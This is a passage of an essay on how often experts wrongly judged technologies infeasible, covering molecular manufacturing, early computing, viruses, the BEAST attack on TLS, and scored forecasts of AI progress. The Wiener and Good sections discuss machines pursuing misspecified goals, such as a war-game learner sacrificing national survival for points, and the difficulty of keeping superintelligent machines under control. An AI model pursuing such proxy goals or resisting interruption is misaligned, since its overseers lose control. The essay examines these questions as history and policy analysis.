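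Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, told a mailing list in May that a new paper had proved sceptics wrong about "sticky fingers", one of Smalley's objections. He explained that microscopes could already position atoms but could not control their bonding at the same time. Control over bonding would answer the objection, but engineers would still need to make the process fast, accurate and able to build its own equipment before it could produce anything like Drexler's factories or the dangers he feared.

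Neglecting those dangers has therefore caused no known harm so far, and the government has saved whatever it would have spent on defences. The doubters have a much better record here than they had with the chain reaction. But the absence of a disaster does not show that ignoring the risk was wise. Chris Phoenix, who co-founded a group that promoted the safe use of molecular manufacturing, told Rawstern that if the government kept ignoring the technology, nobody would study its consequences for policy until it existed, which might be too late. Whether he was right depends on how much warning there would be, and the National Research Council's committee could not even predict which line of research might lead to a working factory.

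## Early computing: thinking machines, viruses and attacks called theoretical

Nobody has built a molecular factory, so nobody knows whether preparing for one would have done any good. But some early disputes about computers were settled when engineers built machines that learn, programs that copy themselves between computers, and a working attack on encrypted web traffic. Each time, some experts had called the development impossible or unimportant, and a few continued to do so after it happened.

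### Turing and the hope that machines cannot think

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing answered several objections to the idea that a machine could think. He proposed a test in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine without seeing them and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years computers would do well enough to give an average interrogator at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

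Turing called one objection to the idea that machines could think "Heads in the Sand". It holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so people should hope and believe that they can't exist. He thought that people seldom said this openly but that it affected most who considered the question. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do. He did not think the argument needed refuting and suggested consolation instead.

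If Turing was right, the first link in the chain can run in reverse, with fear of a technology making people judge it impossible. A more frightening warning might then produce more disbelief. His only evidence was his own impression of people, but fear is a different motive from protecting money or reputation, and it would affect people who had neither at stake.

Turing also described how people can innocently come to doubt what machines can do. A person sees thousands of machines, all of them ugly and useless for anything but one narrow task, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing recalled that a few years earlier, people had been incredulous when someone told them what digital computers could do without explaining how they worked. Explaining how a technology works should reduce this kind of doubt, as British doubts about the atomic bomb began to ease once Frisch and Peierls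 had calculated how much uranium it needed.

The most durable objection came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything, only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's view fit the evidence she had but did not show what later machines could do. He added that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect of them in a hurry.

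### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Ten years later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, blamed Lovelace's idea for public complacency. He wrote that people assumed nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put into it, and concluded that a machine would always remain under human control. On that basis, many had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". Wiener's account is testimony from the period that disbelief lowered concern, but he was on one side of the argument and named none of the people he had in mind.

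Wiener's evidence against them was a checkers program at IBM. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the value of the pieces, and adjusted the weights based on which games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought this was originality by any reasonable standard.

Wiener described dangers that could come from a machine no cleverer than people and with no desires of its own. A machine that works much faster than its operators may do its damage before they understand what it is doing. In one of his examples, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because the plant makes too many bottles to sell before the owner learns that it should have stopped six months earlier. In another, an army trains a learning machine on war games whose scoring does not match what the country wants,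 and the machine wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines had to improve as fast as the machines did. He warned that anyone who started a machine they could not interrupt had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they gave it was the one they really desired.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer laid down.

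Samuel disputed feasibility by denying that a machine could have a will of its own. But the bottle plant has no will either. Its owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them, so Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from describes the accident well. Answering Wiener would take a different argument, such as that people can state their purposes accurately or will always notice a mistake in time to switch the machine off. Someone could accept Samuel's reply about wills and still have good reason to spend money on Wiener's problem.

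The engineer Robert Fano disputed the danger itself. In the magazine feature *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, which included an interview with Wiener, Fano compared a computer to a knife, dangerous only in irresponsible hands, and said nobody would think of banning knives. The same article compares stopping the technology to keeping a river from the sea, and recommends dams and waterworks to control the flow. This is an argument for a kind of safety investment, made by people who saw no threat in the machines themselves.

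Two decades later, Samuel returned to the dispute and, perhaps unintentionally, supplied an argument for the first link. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. He attributed Wiener's "complacency in 1952" partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and said that Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible. According to Samuel, Wiener became almost paranoid about automation in his later years, and his fears turned out to be largely unjustified. Wiener thus became much more worried about machines once he had watched them improve.

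Wiener's earlier writing complicates this account, because he was worried before 1952 as well as after. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he warned in a 1949 essay for *The New York Times* that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to ask, and that factories without workers could bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". Even the 1952 paper, in the passage Samuel quotes, allowed that machines could embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is what goes wrong in the bottle plant. Wiener's low opinion of computers seems to have kept him from worrying about machines with independent purposes, but he still worried about obedient ones.

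The press covered his warnings widely. Freethink, which considers such alarms usually overdone, says that newspapers treated him as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would come to rule people. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature, Burck (1964) placed the fear in a long tradition that included the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Such comparisons draw attention to a warning but also make it easier to dismiss as fiction.

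### Good's machine and the lack of anything to fund

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, did not doubt that an ultraintelligent machine was feasible. In a 1965 paper he defined it as a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

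Like Aston and Joliot-Curie on atomic energy, Good believed in the technology and wanted it soon. Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this passage nearly always omit the paper's first sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His remark about docility also postpones the work of control, because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. On that view, research done beforehand can contribute little, however likely the machine is to arrive.

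Wiener asked scientists to use "the full strength of our imagination" to foresee where their inventions might lead, which was too general a request to budget for. Szilard, by contrast, had asked for £2,000 to test 92 elements, which a sceptic could refuse. Wiener's article contains no such specific request, so it isn't evidence that disbelief blocked a particular piece of work.

A funder in 1960 could have paid researchers to study Samuel's checkers program. They might have given it a slightly wrong goal, watched what strategy it learned, and tested whether a person could spot the mistake from the weights. Those weights stood for features that players already had names for. Today's largest systems have many billions of unlabeled weights, so techniques for reading the weights in Samuel's program would have carried over badly. Ord expected specific research to lose value in this way. A small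 group of people who took the problem seriously and trained successors would probably have stayed useful for longer than their results.

Such a group would have had a long time to work, since funders gave AI safety little money until about 2015, some 55 years after Wiener's article. It might also have spent those years on the wrong machines. Wiener thought that "for a long time at least" the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level. Whether anyone can do useful work so far ahead was still an open question in 2013. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) describes how the institute asked Jonah Sinick to examine historical attempts to plan decades ahead and look for what predicts success, because it hoped to influence AI-related events at least that far off.

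### Viruses in theory and in the classroom

Computer viruses caused damage a few years after the warning about them, and cheap defences were available. A virus is code that copies itself into other programs, so that anyone who runs one of them spreads it further. In a 1949 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann described programs that copy themselves. Time magazine suggested in a 1988 report on viruses that most of his colleagues found the idea too fantastic to take seriously. About ten years after the paper, three young programmers at Bell Laboratories turned the idea into a game called Core War, in which self-copying programs were written to destroy each other in a computer's memory.

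The players had seen such programs work, and as a precaution they kept an unspoken vow not to tell the public how the game worked. Once engineers began connecting computers, one of these programs could have escaped. According to *Time*, the secrecy ended in 1983, when the programmer Ken Thompson explained self-copying programs in a prize lecture. In May 1984, the columnist A. K. Dewdney described Core War in *Scientific American* and offered readers the guidelines for $2.

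Other people had already developed computer viruses independently. *A Computer Virus Primer* (Spafford, Heaphy and Ferbrache, 1989) reports that viruses existed on Apple II computers as early as 1981. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, had the idea for one during a security seminar. He wrote it within a week and demonstrated it to the class.

Cohen then measured how fast viruses could spread. McLellan (1988) reports in the *New York Times* article *Computer Systems Under Siege* that Cohen's research in 1983 and 1984 showed that an intruder could take over most mainframes within an hour, and even a huge international network within days. Passwords and permissions gave little protection, because a virus travels inside programs that people are entitled to run. Cohen warned about viruses at a conference in Toronto in September 1984, and in March 1985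 *Scientific American* printed a letter from two Italian programmers that in effect explained how to write one for small computers.

Cohen also proved that no program can decide with certainty whether another program is a virus. Given a supposedly perfect detector, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, copies itself if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus", so either verdict would be wrong. Solomon remarks in *A Brief History of PC Viruses* that nobody had ever thought perfect detection was possible. A detector can still be very useful if it recognises the viruses that people have encountered.

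By the end of 1984, a researcher had publicly shown that viruses worked and reported how quickly they did so. Brain, the first virus for the IBM PC, began to spread in January 1986, sixteen months after the Toronto paper. Spafford and colleagues counted the new viruses that followed.

| Year | New IBM PC viruses |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 1 |
| 1987 | 5 |
| 1988 | 5 |
| 1989, to August | 10 |

They also counted 57 minor variants. Solomon puts the total at about 1,000 by December 1991.

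### Who paid for protection in 1988

In his history of computer viruses, Alan Solomon, who ran a British antivirus company, dates the last arguments about whether they existed to 1988. He recalls that Peter Norton, whose utility programs were popular with PC owners, told an interviewer that viruses were an urban legend, like the crocodiles in New York's sewers. An unnamed British expert claimed to have a proof that they were imaginary. The Norton story has become a standard example of expert error, partly because Symantec launched Norton AntiVirus in December 1990, but it depends on Solomon's memory.

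Several viruses were already in circulation when these men made their judgments, and anyone with an infected disk could have shown them one. People can evidently go on believing a technology is infeasible after it has arrived if the evidence is scattered and the victims keep quiet, as companies generally did, according to Time.

Solomon writes that the small firms selling protection in 1988 sold very little, even at prices as low as £5 or $10, because nobody would pay "serious cash to solve a potential problem". Meanwhile three viruses, Stoned, Cascade and Jerusalem, spread unnoticed and infected so many disks and files that they would never become rare. Stoned alone later accounted for more than a quarter of all outbreaks. If he is right, a delay of about a year did permanent harm. But Solomon had antivirus software to sell, which gave him a reason to make this claim, and Time noted that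 consultants and the computer press also had an interest in making the threat sound dramatic.

The best independent support comes from people who changed their minds. Time reported that the number of people who dismissed the threat was "getting smaller with every outbreak". Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, came to believe in the threat when viruses hit some of his associates. At the University of Delaware, which had no product to sell, a manager responded to a virus by immediately buying six antivirus products and starting to check all of the roughly 3,000 floppy disks on campus. One seller described "panic buying by those who have already been hit". This fits Solomon's claim that customers paid for damage and not for potential problems, but not his account of a year in which hardly anyone bought. Time estimated that viruses had hit 250,000 computers in nine months,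 so by late 1988 the United States, at least, had plenty of frightened customers.

According to Solomon, IBM also began to take viruses very seriously only after the Cascade virus broke out at one of its own sites and the company had to warn customers who might have caught it there.

Inaction had other causes besides disbelief, which may not have been the main one among officials. Dennis Steinauer, a security specialist at the National Bureau of Standards, told McLellan in January 1988 that "we're all very vulnerable". But his bureau planned no immediate recommendation, which he attributed to its limited resources and its preference for problems that had solutions. An engineer who had attended a conference on the subject said that nobody really knew what to do about viruses. William Murray, a security consultant, agreed that there was no general defence, and said the obvious response, to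 stop sharing programs, was almost as disruptive as an attack. Like Steinauer and the engineer, Murray did not doubt that viruses were feasible, but he did doubt the danger, arguing that most people want the world to work and that society is full of weaknesses nobody exploits.

Dewdney, who had helped make the idea of computer viruses famous, told Time that he had at first thought the outbreaks were "much ado about nothing" but now considered them a bigger threat than he had imagined. Besides proving that viruses could exist, the outbreaks showed how many people were willing to release one, which Cohen's classroom demonstration could not.

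Some protection would have been possible earlier. A program can record a checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents, for each file and raise an alarm if it changes. Unlike a scanner that looks for known viruses, this works on viruses nobody has seen before. It might have caught the Jerusalem virus, which Israeli programmers discovered only because a mistake in its code made it infect the same programs hundreds of times until they filled the disks. Yuval Rakavy, the student who examined it, recognised it at once because he knew the *Scientific American* letter, so publishing the blueprint helped at least one defender, whatever its effect on attackers.

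Safer computers would have taken much longer. Spafford and colleagues explain that engineers designed the personal computer for one trusted user and gave it almost no security. Newer chips and operating systems could isolate programs from one another, but old software often would not run on them, and replacing working equipment was expensive. Even a manufacturer that believed Cohen completely in 1984 could not have moved most of its customers to safer machines by 1988.

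The following year, people overreacted to Datacrime, a virus that hardly anyone had. It could wipe a disk on any day after 12 October, but it spread poorly. Magazines exaggerated the threat, and the Dutch police sold a $1 detector that raised so many false alarms that they had to recall it. Large Dutch companies asked IBM what it was doing about the virus, and in September 1989 IBM sent its customers a scanner it had previously used only internally. The customers found almost no Datacrime, but they found some ordinary viruses that nobody had made them look for before the scare.

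### Flaws called "completely theoretical"

In computer security, calling a flaw "theoretical" can mean that nobody has yet written an attack for it, or that nobody could use it in practice. Only the second is a judgment about feasibility, but a company that prefers not to repair a flaw can easily let customers assume that meaning when it knows only that no attack has been written.

L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, built its reputation on showing that attacks called theoretical could work in practice. Its website quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", above the group's motto, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". OSVDB's *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!* reports what former members remembered about the quotation's origin. One of them, known as Weld Pond, recalled that a Microsoft spokesperson had dismissed a flaw as theoretical and that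 the group had written a working attack in reply. The members dated the motto to about 1995 but could not agree on which flaw was involved. The quotation is known from L0pht's website, a later book and the members' memories, rather than from an original Microsoft statement.

The general pattern has better support than the quotation. Mudge, another member, told OSVDB that a Microsoft article had described his password-cracking program, L0phtCrack, as a theoretical risk and not an actual one. In iTnews' *Why we need hackers*, he says the program could usually recover almost all the passwords on a Windows machine. He also says Microsoft has improved greatly since its early "completely theoretical" replies. Mudge had an interest in promoting himself and selling L0phtCrack, but his praise for a former opponent suggests he wasn't speaking out of a grudge.

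Demonstrating an attack did not always lead to the right precaution. Mudge thought L0phtCrack proved that Windows stored passwords so badly that choosing better ones was nearly pointless and networks had to isolate those machines. Organisations accepted that the attack was real, but they responded by buying L0phtCrack to check whether their staff were choosing strong passwords.

Microsoft's change of attitude doesn't show whether it had sincerely thought the flaw was harmless or had wanted to save money. A firm with either motive would change its position after seeing an attack work, because the attack would disprove the sincere belief and make the excuse unconvincing.

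### The flaw in TLS 1.0

A clearer test came in September 2011. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a web browser and a website. Many of its ciphers scramble a message in fixed-size blocks. If identical blocks always came out the same, an eavesdropper could spot repetitions, so the software mixes each block with the scrambled version of the one before. The first block needs a starting value instead, which should be impossible to guess. In TLS 1.0, the starting value for each new message was the last scrambled block of the previous message, which an eavesdropper had already seen. An eavesdropper who could also make the victim's browser send text of their choosing could test guesses about secret parts of the traffic, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

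The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 allow chosen plaintext attack in CBC modes* (2011) credits Wei Dai and Bodo Möller with identifying the flaw and gives 8 February 2002 as the date it became public. The engineers who maintain TLS fixed the flaw in version 1.1, published in 2006, and kept the fix in version 1.2 in 2008. In September 2011, more than nine and a half years after the flaw became public and about five years after the fix, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated BEAST, a program that used the flaw to read encrypted cookies from a browser.

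Hardly anybody was using the repair. Microsoft's *Taming the Beast (Browser Exploit Against SSL/TLS)* describes which software supported it that autumn.

| Software | TLS 1.1 or 1.2 in autumn 2011 |
|---|---|
| Chrome, Firefox and Safari | No |
| Opera, from version 10 | Yes |
| Internet Explorer 8 and 9 on Windows 7 | Yes, if the user switched it on |
| Windows Server 2008 R2 | Yes, if the administrator switched it on |
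| Older versions of Windows | No |
| OpenSSL, and so the Apache web server | No |

A connection gets the repair only if the browser and the website both support it, so the share of protected traffic must have been smaller than the share of browsers or the share of websites with support. For example, if 10% of browsers and 5% of websites had supported TLS 1.1, and the two were unrelated, only 0.5% of connections could have used it. Schneier on Security's *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against SSL 3.0/TLS 1.0* (2011) quotes a report from the same week that most browsers and web servers did not yet support the newer versions of TLS.

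Adoption of TLS 1.1 and 1.2 was still slow after the BEAST demonstration. OpenSSL, the library that much of the web relied on, added both versions in March 2012, but Firefox did not turn them on by default until February 2014. BEAST may have had little to do with OpenSSL's release, because a change that large takes a long time to write.

Insiders later said they had not thought the attack was practical. In ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011), Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, wrote that people had believed such attacks to be "largely theoretical". Microsoft's post says much the same. Both posts came after the demonstration, when this was a natural way to explain the delay.

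### Compatibility as a rival explanation

Langley's post also contains the best evidence for a different explanation, that compatibility problems held back a fix. A second fix, which needed no new standard, was to send an empty message before each real one so that an attacker could no longer predict the starting value. OpenSSL included this trick but left it off by default because some other software could not handle it. Chrome's engineers had tried it and given up for the same reason. When Duong and Rizzo warned them privately, several months before the public demonstration, the engineers tried it again, found that it still broke too many sites, and removed it.

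This shows that compatibility was a real obstacle, not just an excuse. The engineers by then knew the attack worked and had good reason to want a fix, but they still could not use this one.

TLS 1.1 had a similar problem. Browsers retried failed connections with the older SSL 3.0 because some websites ran faulty software, and an attacker could deliberately make a connection fail. Langley concluded that even a browser and a website that both supported TLS 1.1 would have remained exposed. An early switch would therefore have given less protection than one might expect from the dates, unless browsers had also stopped falling back to SSL 3.0, which would have locked their users out of the faulty sites.

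There was also a reasonable case for waiting. An attacker needed a fast connection on the victim's path to the internet, usually by sharing the same wireless network, and could carry out easier attacks from that position. Chrome's team had just fixed a flaw that a victim could trigger by visiting a web page, and Langley considered flaws of that kind far more serious. If this attack could do only modest damage and preventing it would break websites for millions of people, the break-even probability was high, and a team might have waited even if it thought an attack quite likely.

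But compatibility only partly explains why the flaw went unfixed. After the private warning, the engineer Xuelei Fan suggested another workaround that looked likely to break fewer sites, and by the day of the public demonstration Google was testing it in trial versions of Chrome. The workaround didn't depend on BEAST, and the flaw had been public since 2002, so someone would probably have found the workaround sooner if more people had thought the attack practical enough to justify the effort. Because doubts about the attack kept engineers from looking for a less disruptive fix, compatibility seemed to be the decisive obstacle.

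Precautions that caused little disruption went ahead despite the same doubts. TLS 1.1 fixed the flaw five years before anyone exploited it, since changing a specification doesn't break anyone's website. Google had long set its servers to prefer a cipher called RC4, partly because of past problems with the block method, so they were not vulnerable. CERT recommended RC4 to everyone as a stopgap, but researchers later found serious weaknesses in it, and in 2015 the standards body banned it from TLS.

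### What the demonstration changed

Of these cases, BEAST comes closest to isolating the effect of a demonstration. Langley stressed that Duong and Rizzo had not discovered a new flaw in TLS. The weakness, the published repair, the faulty websites and the companies responsible were the same before and after the warning, but now a working attack existed. Chrome's engineers retried an abandoned fix and began testing a new one, and Microsoft issued an advisory and a temporary fix on 26 September, within days of the public demonstration. Compatibility problems can explain why this work took so long to protect anybody, but not the burst of work itself, because those problems had not eased.

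In other cases, proof was not the only thing that could have changed minds. Peierls's turn to secrecy coincided with the outbreak of war. The virus sceptics changed their minds after they or their colleagues had lost data, so they were reacting to harm as well as to evidence. No single event settled the argument between Wiener and Samuel. BEAST arrived with no reported victims, and the researchers behind it had given browser makers time to prepare.

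The comparison still does not isolate the effect of belief. A working attack makes a flaw more dangerous as well as more believable, because other people can copy it, so even engineers who had always believed in the attack would have had reason to hurry. Newspapers also covered the demonstration, and a company may respond to embarrassment without changing its view of how likely an attack is. The case is also famous because the theoretical attack turned out to be practical. Researchers publish many flaws that nobody exploits, and a browser team that had treated all of them as urgent would have broken many websites without preventing any attacks in those cases.

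The case also shows how little time is left for repairs once an attack has been demonstrated. If people widely accepted that BEAST was possible only after the private warning, browser makers had several months before the attack became public, but the full repair needed years. Work begun in 2006, when the repaired standard appeared, would have started five years earlier, though it would have fully protected users only if someone had also dealt with the faulty websites. The planned switch to quantum-resistant encryption also requires both ends of a connection to change, so a similar wait for proof would leave most traffic exposed.

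## How often judgments of infeasibility have been right

The doubters in these cases were wrong about the chain reaction and about BEAST, but so far they have been right about molecular manufacturing. A minister whose advisers call a device impossible would want to know how often such advice is wrong. If such advice proves wrong one time in twenty while the locks are in service, the prisons ministry is exactly at its 5% break-even probability.

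### Famous mistakes and forgotten successes

In magazine articles in 1901 and 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that nobody would build a practical flying machine without some new metal or force. Like Rutherford, he attached a condition, limiting his argument to "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force". He was wrong even with that condition, because the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 using only a petrol engine, wood and cloth. Writers have used him as an example of expert error ever since.

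Stories about doubters who were proved wrong cannot show how often doubters are wrong, because they are chosen for their outcome and leave out the doubters who were right. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has ever built one. In 1989 two chemists said they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Most physicists soon rejected the claim, and no power source has come of it.

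The hafnium bomb is a closer parallel to the dangers in this history. In the late 1990s a team in Texas reported that X-rays could make a rare form of the metal hafnium release its stored energy quickly, which suggested a new kind of small, powerful weapon. Other physicists argued the effect was not real, and more sensitive experiments failed to find it. The Pentagon paid for research anyway, but no such weapon exists, so a government that had built defences against it would have wasted its money.

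These examples are as selective as the story about Newcomb. Even a complete list would not give a final error rate, because a working machine could still refute any claim of impossibility that has held so far. Anyone who checked Newcomb's claim in 1902 would have marked it correct. The measured error rate for a fixed set of such claims can therefore rise over time but not fall. A minister needs the rate over a definite period, such as the time the protective work would take.

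### Scored forecasts of technology

Some researchers have avoided choosing forecasts by how they turned out by taking every checkable forecast from documents written before the outcomes were known. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that made them ask what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least that of a good prediction that had come true.

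By Albright's scoring, about 45% of the 100 forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list came true. The best forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident (*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, 2016). A critic who had rejected all 100 forecasts would have been right slightly more often than Kahn and Wiener were.

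Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also scored dates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a date as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years. Carie Mullins, one of the team, applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including 128 about technology.

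The most favourable score comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s works, including one novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Judges' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
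| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Happened within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Same rule | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | A tested, marketed or fielded system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |

The scoring rules account for much of the spread. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that prediction as correct, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the weapon didn't arrive between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction.

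The studies agree more closely on which technologies were forecast most accurately. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for information technologies and 65% for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Albright found about 80% accuracy in computing and communications and less than 50% in other fields. Someone who routinely doubted forecasts would therefore have been wrong more often about computers than about machinery.

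### Too early or too late

For safety investment, the direction of a forecast's error matters as much as its size. People may prepare too soon for a technology that comes later than predicted, but they may have no protection from one that comes sooner. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to predict a technology too early as too late, and Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts.

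This balance applies only to events that had happened. Mullins set aside 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. Of the other 423 events, 236 had occurred, on average about a year earlier than predicted. The remaining 187 had not occurred, so they have no error in years to average. Some were predictions of a figure for a particular year, which can no longer come true, but any new technology among them will arrive later than predicted, if at all. Counting these cases would increase the share of forecasts that were too early.

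The split is clearest in forecasts based on expert opinion. Mullins had 58 of these, nearly all from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. Nineteen of the predicted events had occurred, on average six years sooner than the experts expected, and 39 had not occurred. A government that relied on these experts would have been unprepared for some technologies and would have prepared for about twice as many that had not arrived. But Fye and colleagues had found that expert methods were the best at predicting whether something would happen, so the result may reflect the RAND study more than experts in general.

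### Has anyone scored claims of impossibility?

None of these studies isolates claims that a technology cannot be built. Kahn and Wiener's list contains only things they expected to happen. Kott and Perconti's includes five negative forecasts, all by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He predicted, for example, that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms and that networks could not distribute images on the battlefield. The study does not score these five separately, and they concern what would exist in 2020, not what was possible. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, though they consider that kind of failure just as serious.

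A study of mental health care, which they describe, came closer. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not, and thirty years later 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Without knowing how the five errors were divided, one can say only that the error rate for the nine negative predictions was between 0% and 56%.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), the nearest thing to a direct test, compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, which gives no support to the idea that doubters are more likely to be right. But predictions of no change are a much broader category than judgments of infeasibility, since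 people can also make them because they expect a new machine to be unpopular or expensive.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed several of these studies, including the one by Mullins, which he had commissioned, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. There is usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters chose easy questions. Few forecasts include probabilities, which matters most here because "it will not happen" could mean a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance, and the prisons ministry should buy its locks in the first case and wait in the second.

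### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

More recent forecasters have stated their probabilities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

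| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too doubtful, the superforecasters more so than the experts. One unlikely outcome would be weak evidence of this, but all four occurred. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. They were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them, but the superforecasters' figures still imply a chance of at most 2.3%, the probability they gave the Olympiad outcome. The experts' figures imply a chance between 0.2% and 8.6%.

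None of these forecasters called the results impossible, but a minister who considered only outcomes with at least a 5% chance would have paid attention to the Olympiad result on the experts' advice and ignored it on the superforecasters'.

The same people were too hopeful about climate technology, so their doubts about AI did not come from a general habit of pessimism. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

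Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change worked well overall but badly for AI. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so the scores are not a guide to whose long-term fears deserve more trust.

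Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran two contests in forecasting AI progress between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI systems scored far higher on tests such as MATH than most forecasters expected. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in mid-2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, AI researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a high school history essay.

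### AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who already expected fast progress made mistakes in both directions. The 421 participants in the survey that Epoch AI analysed gave these median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
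| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

One of the participants' errors was to underestimate a dangerous capability. OpenAI raised its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which the median participant had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so one year's scores are not enough to tell whose timeline was better.

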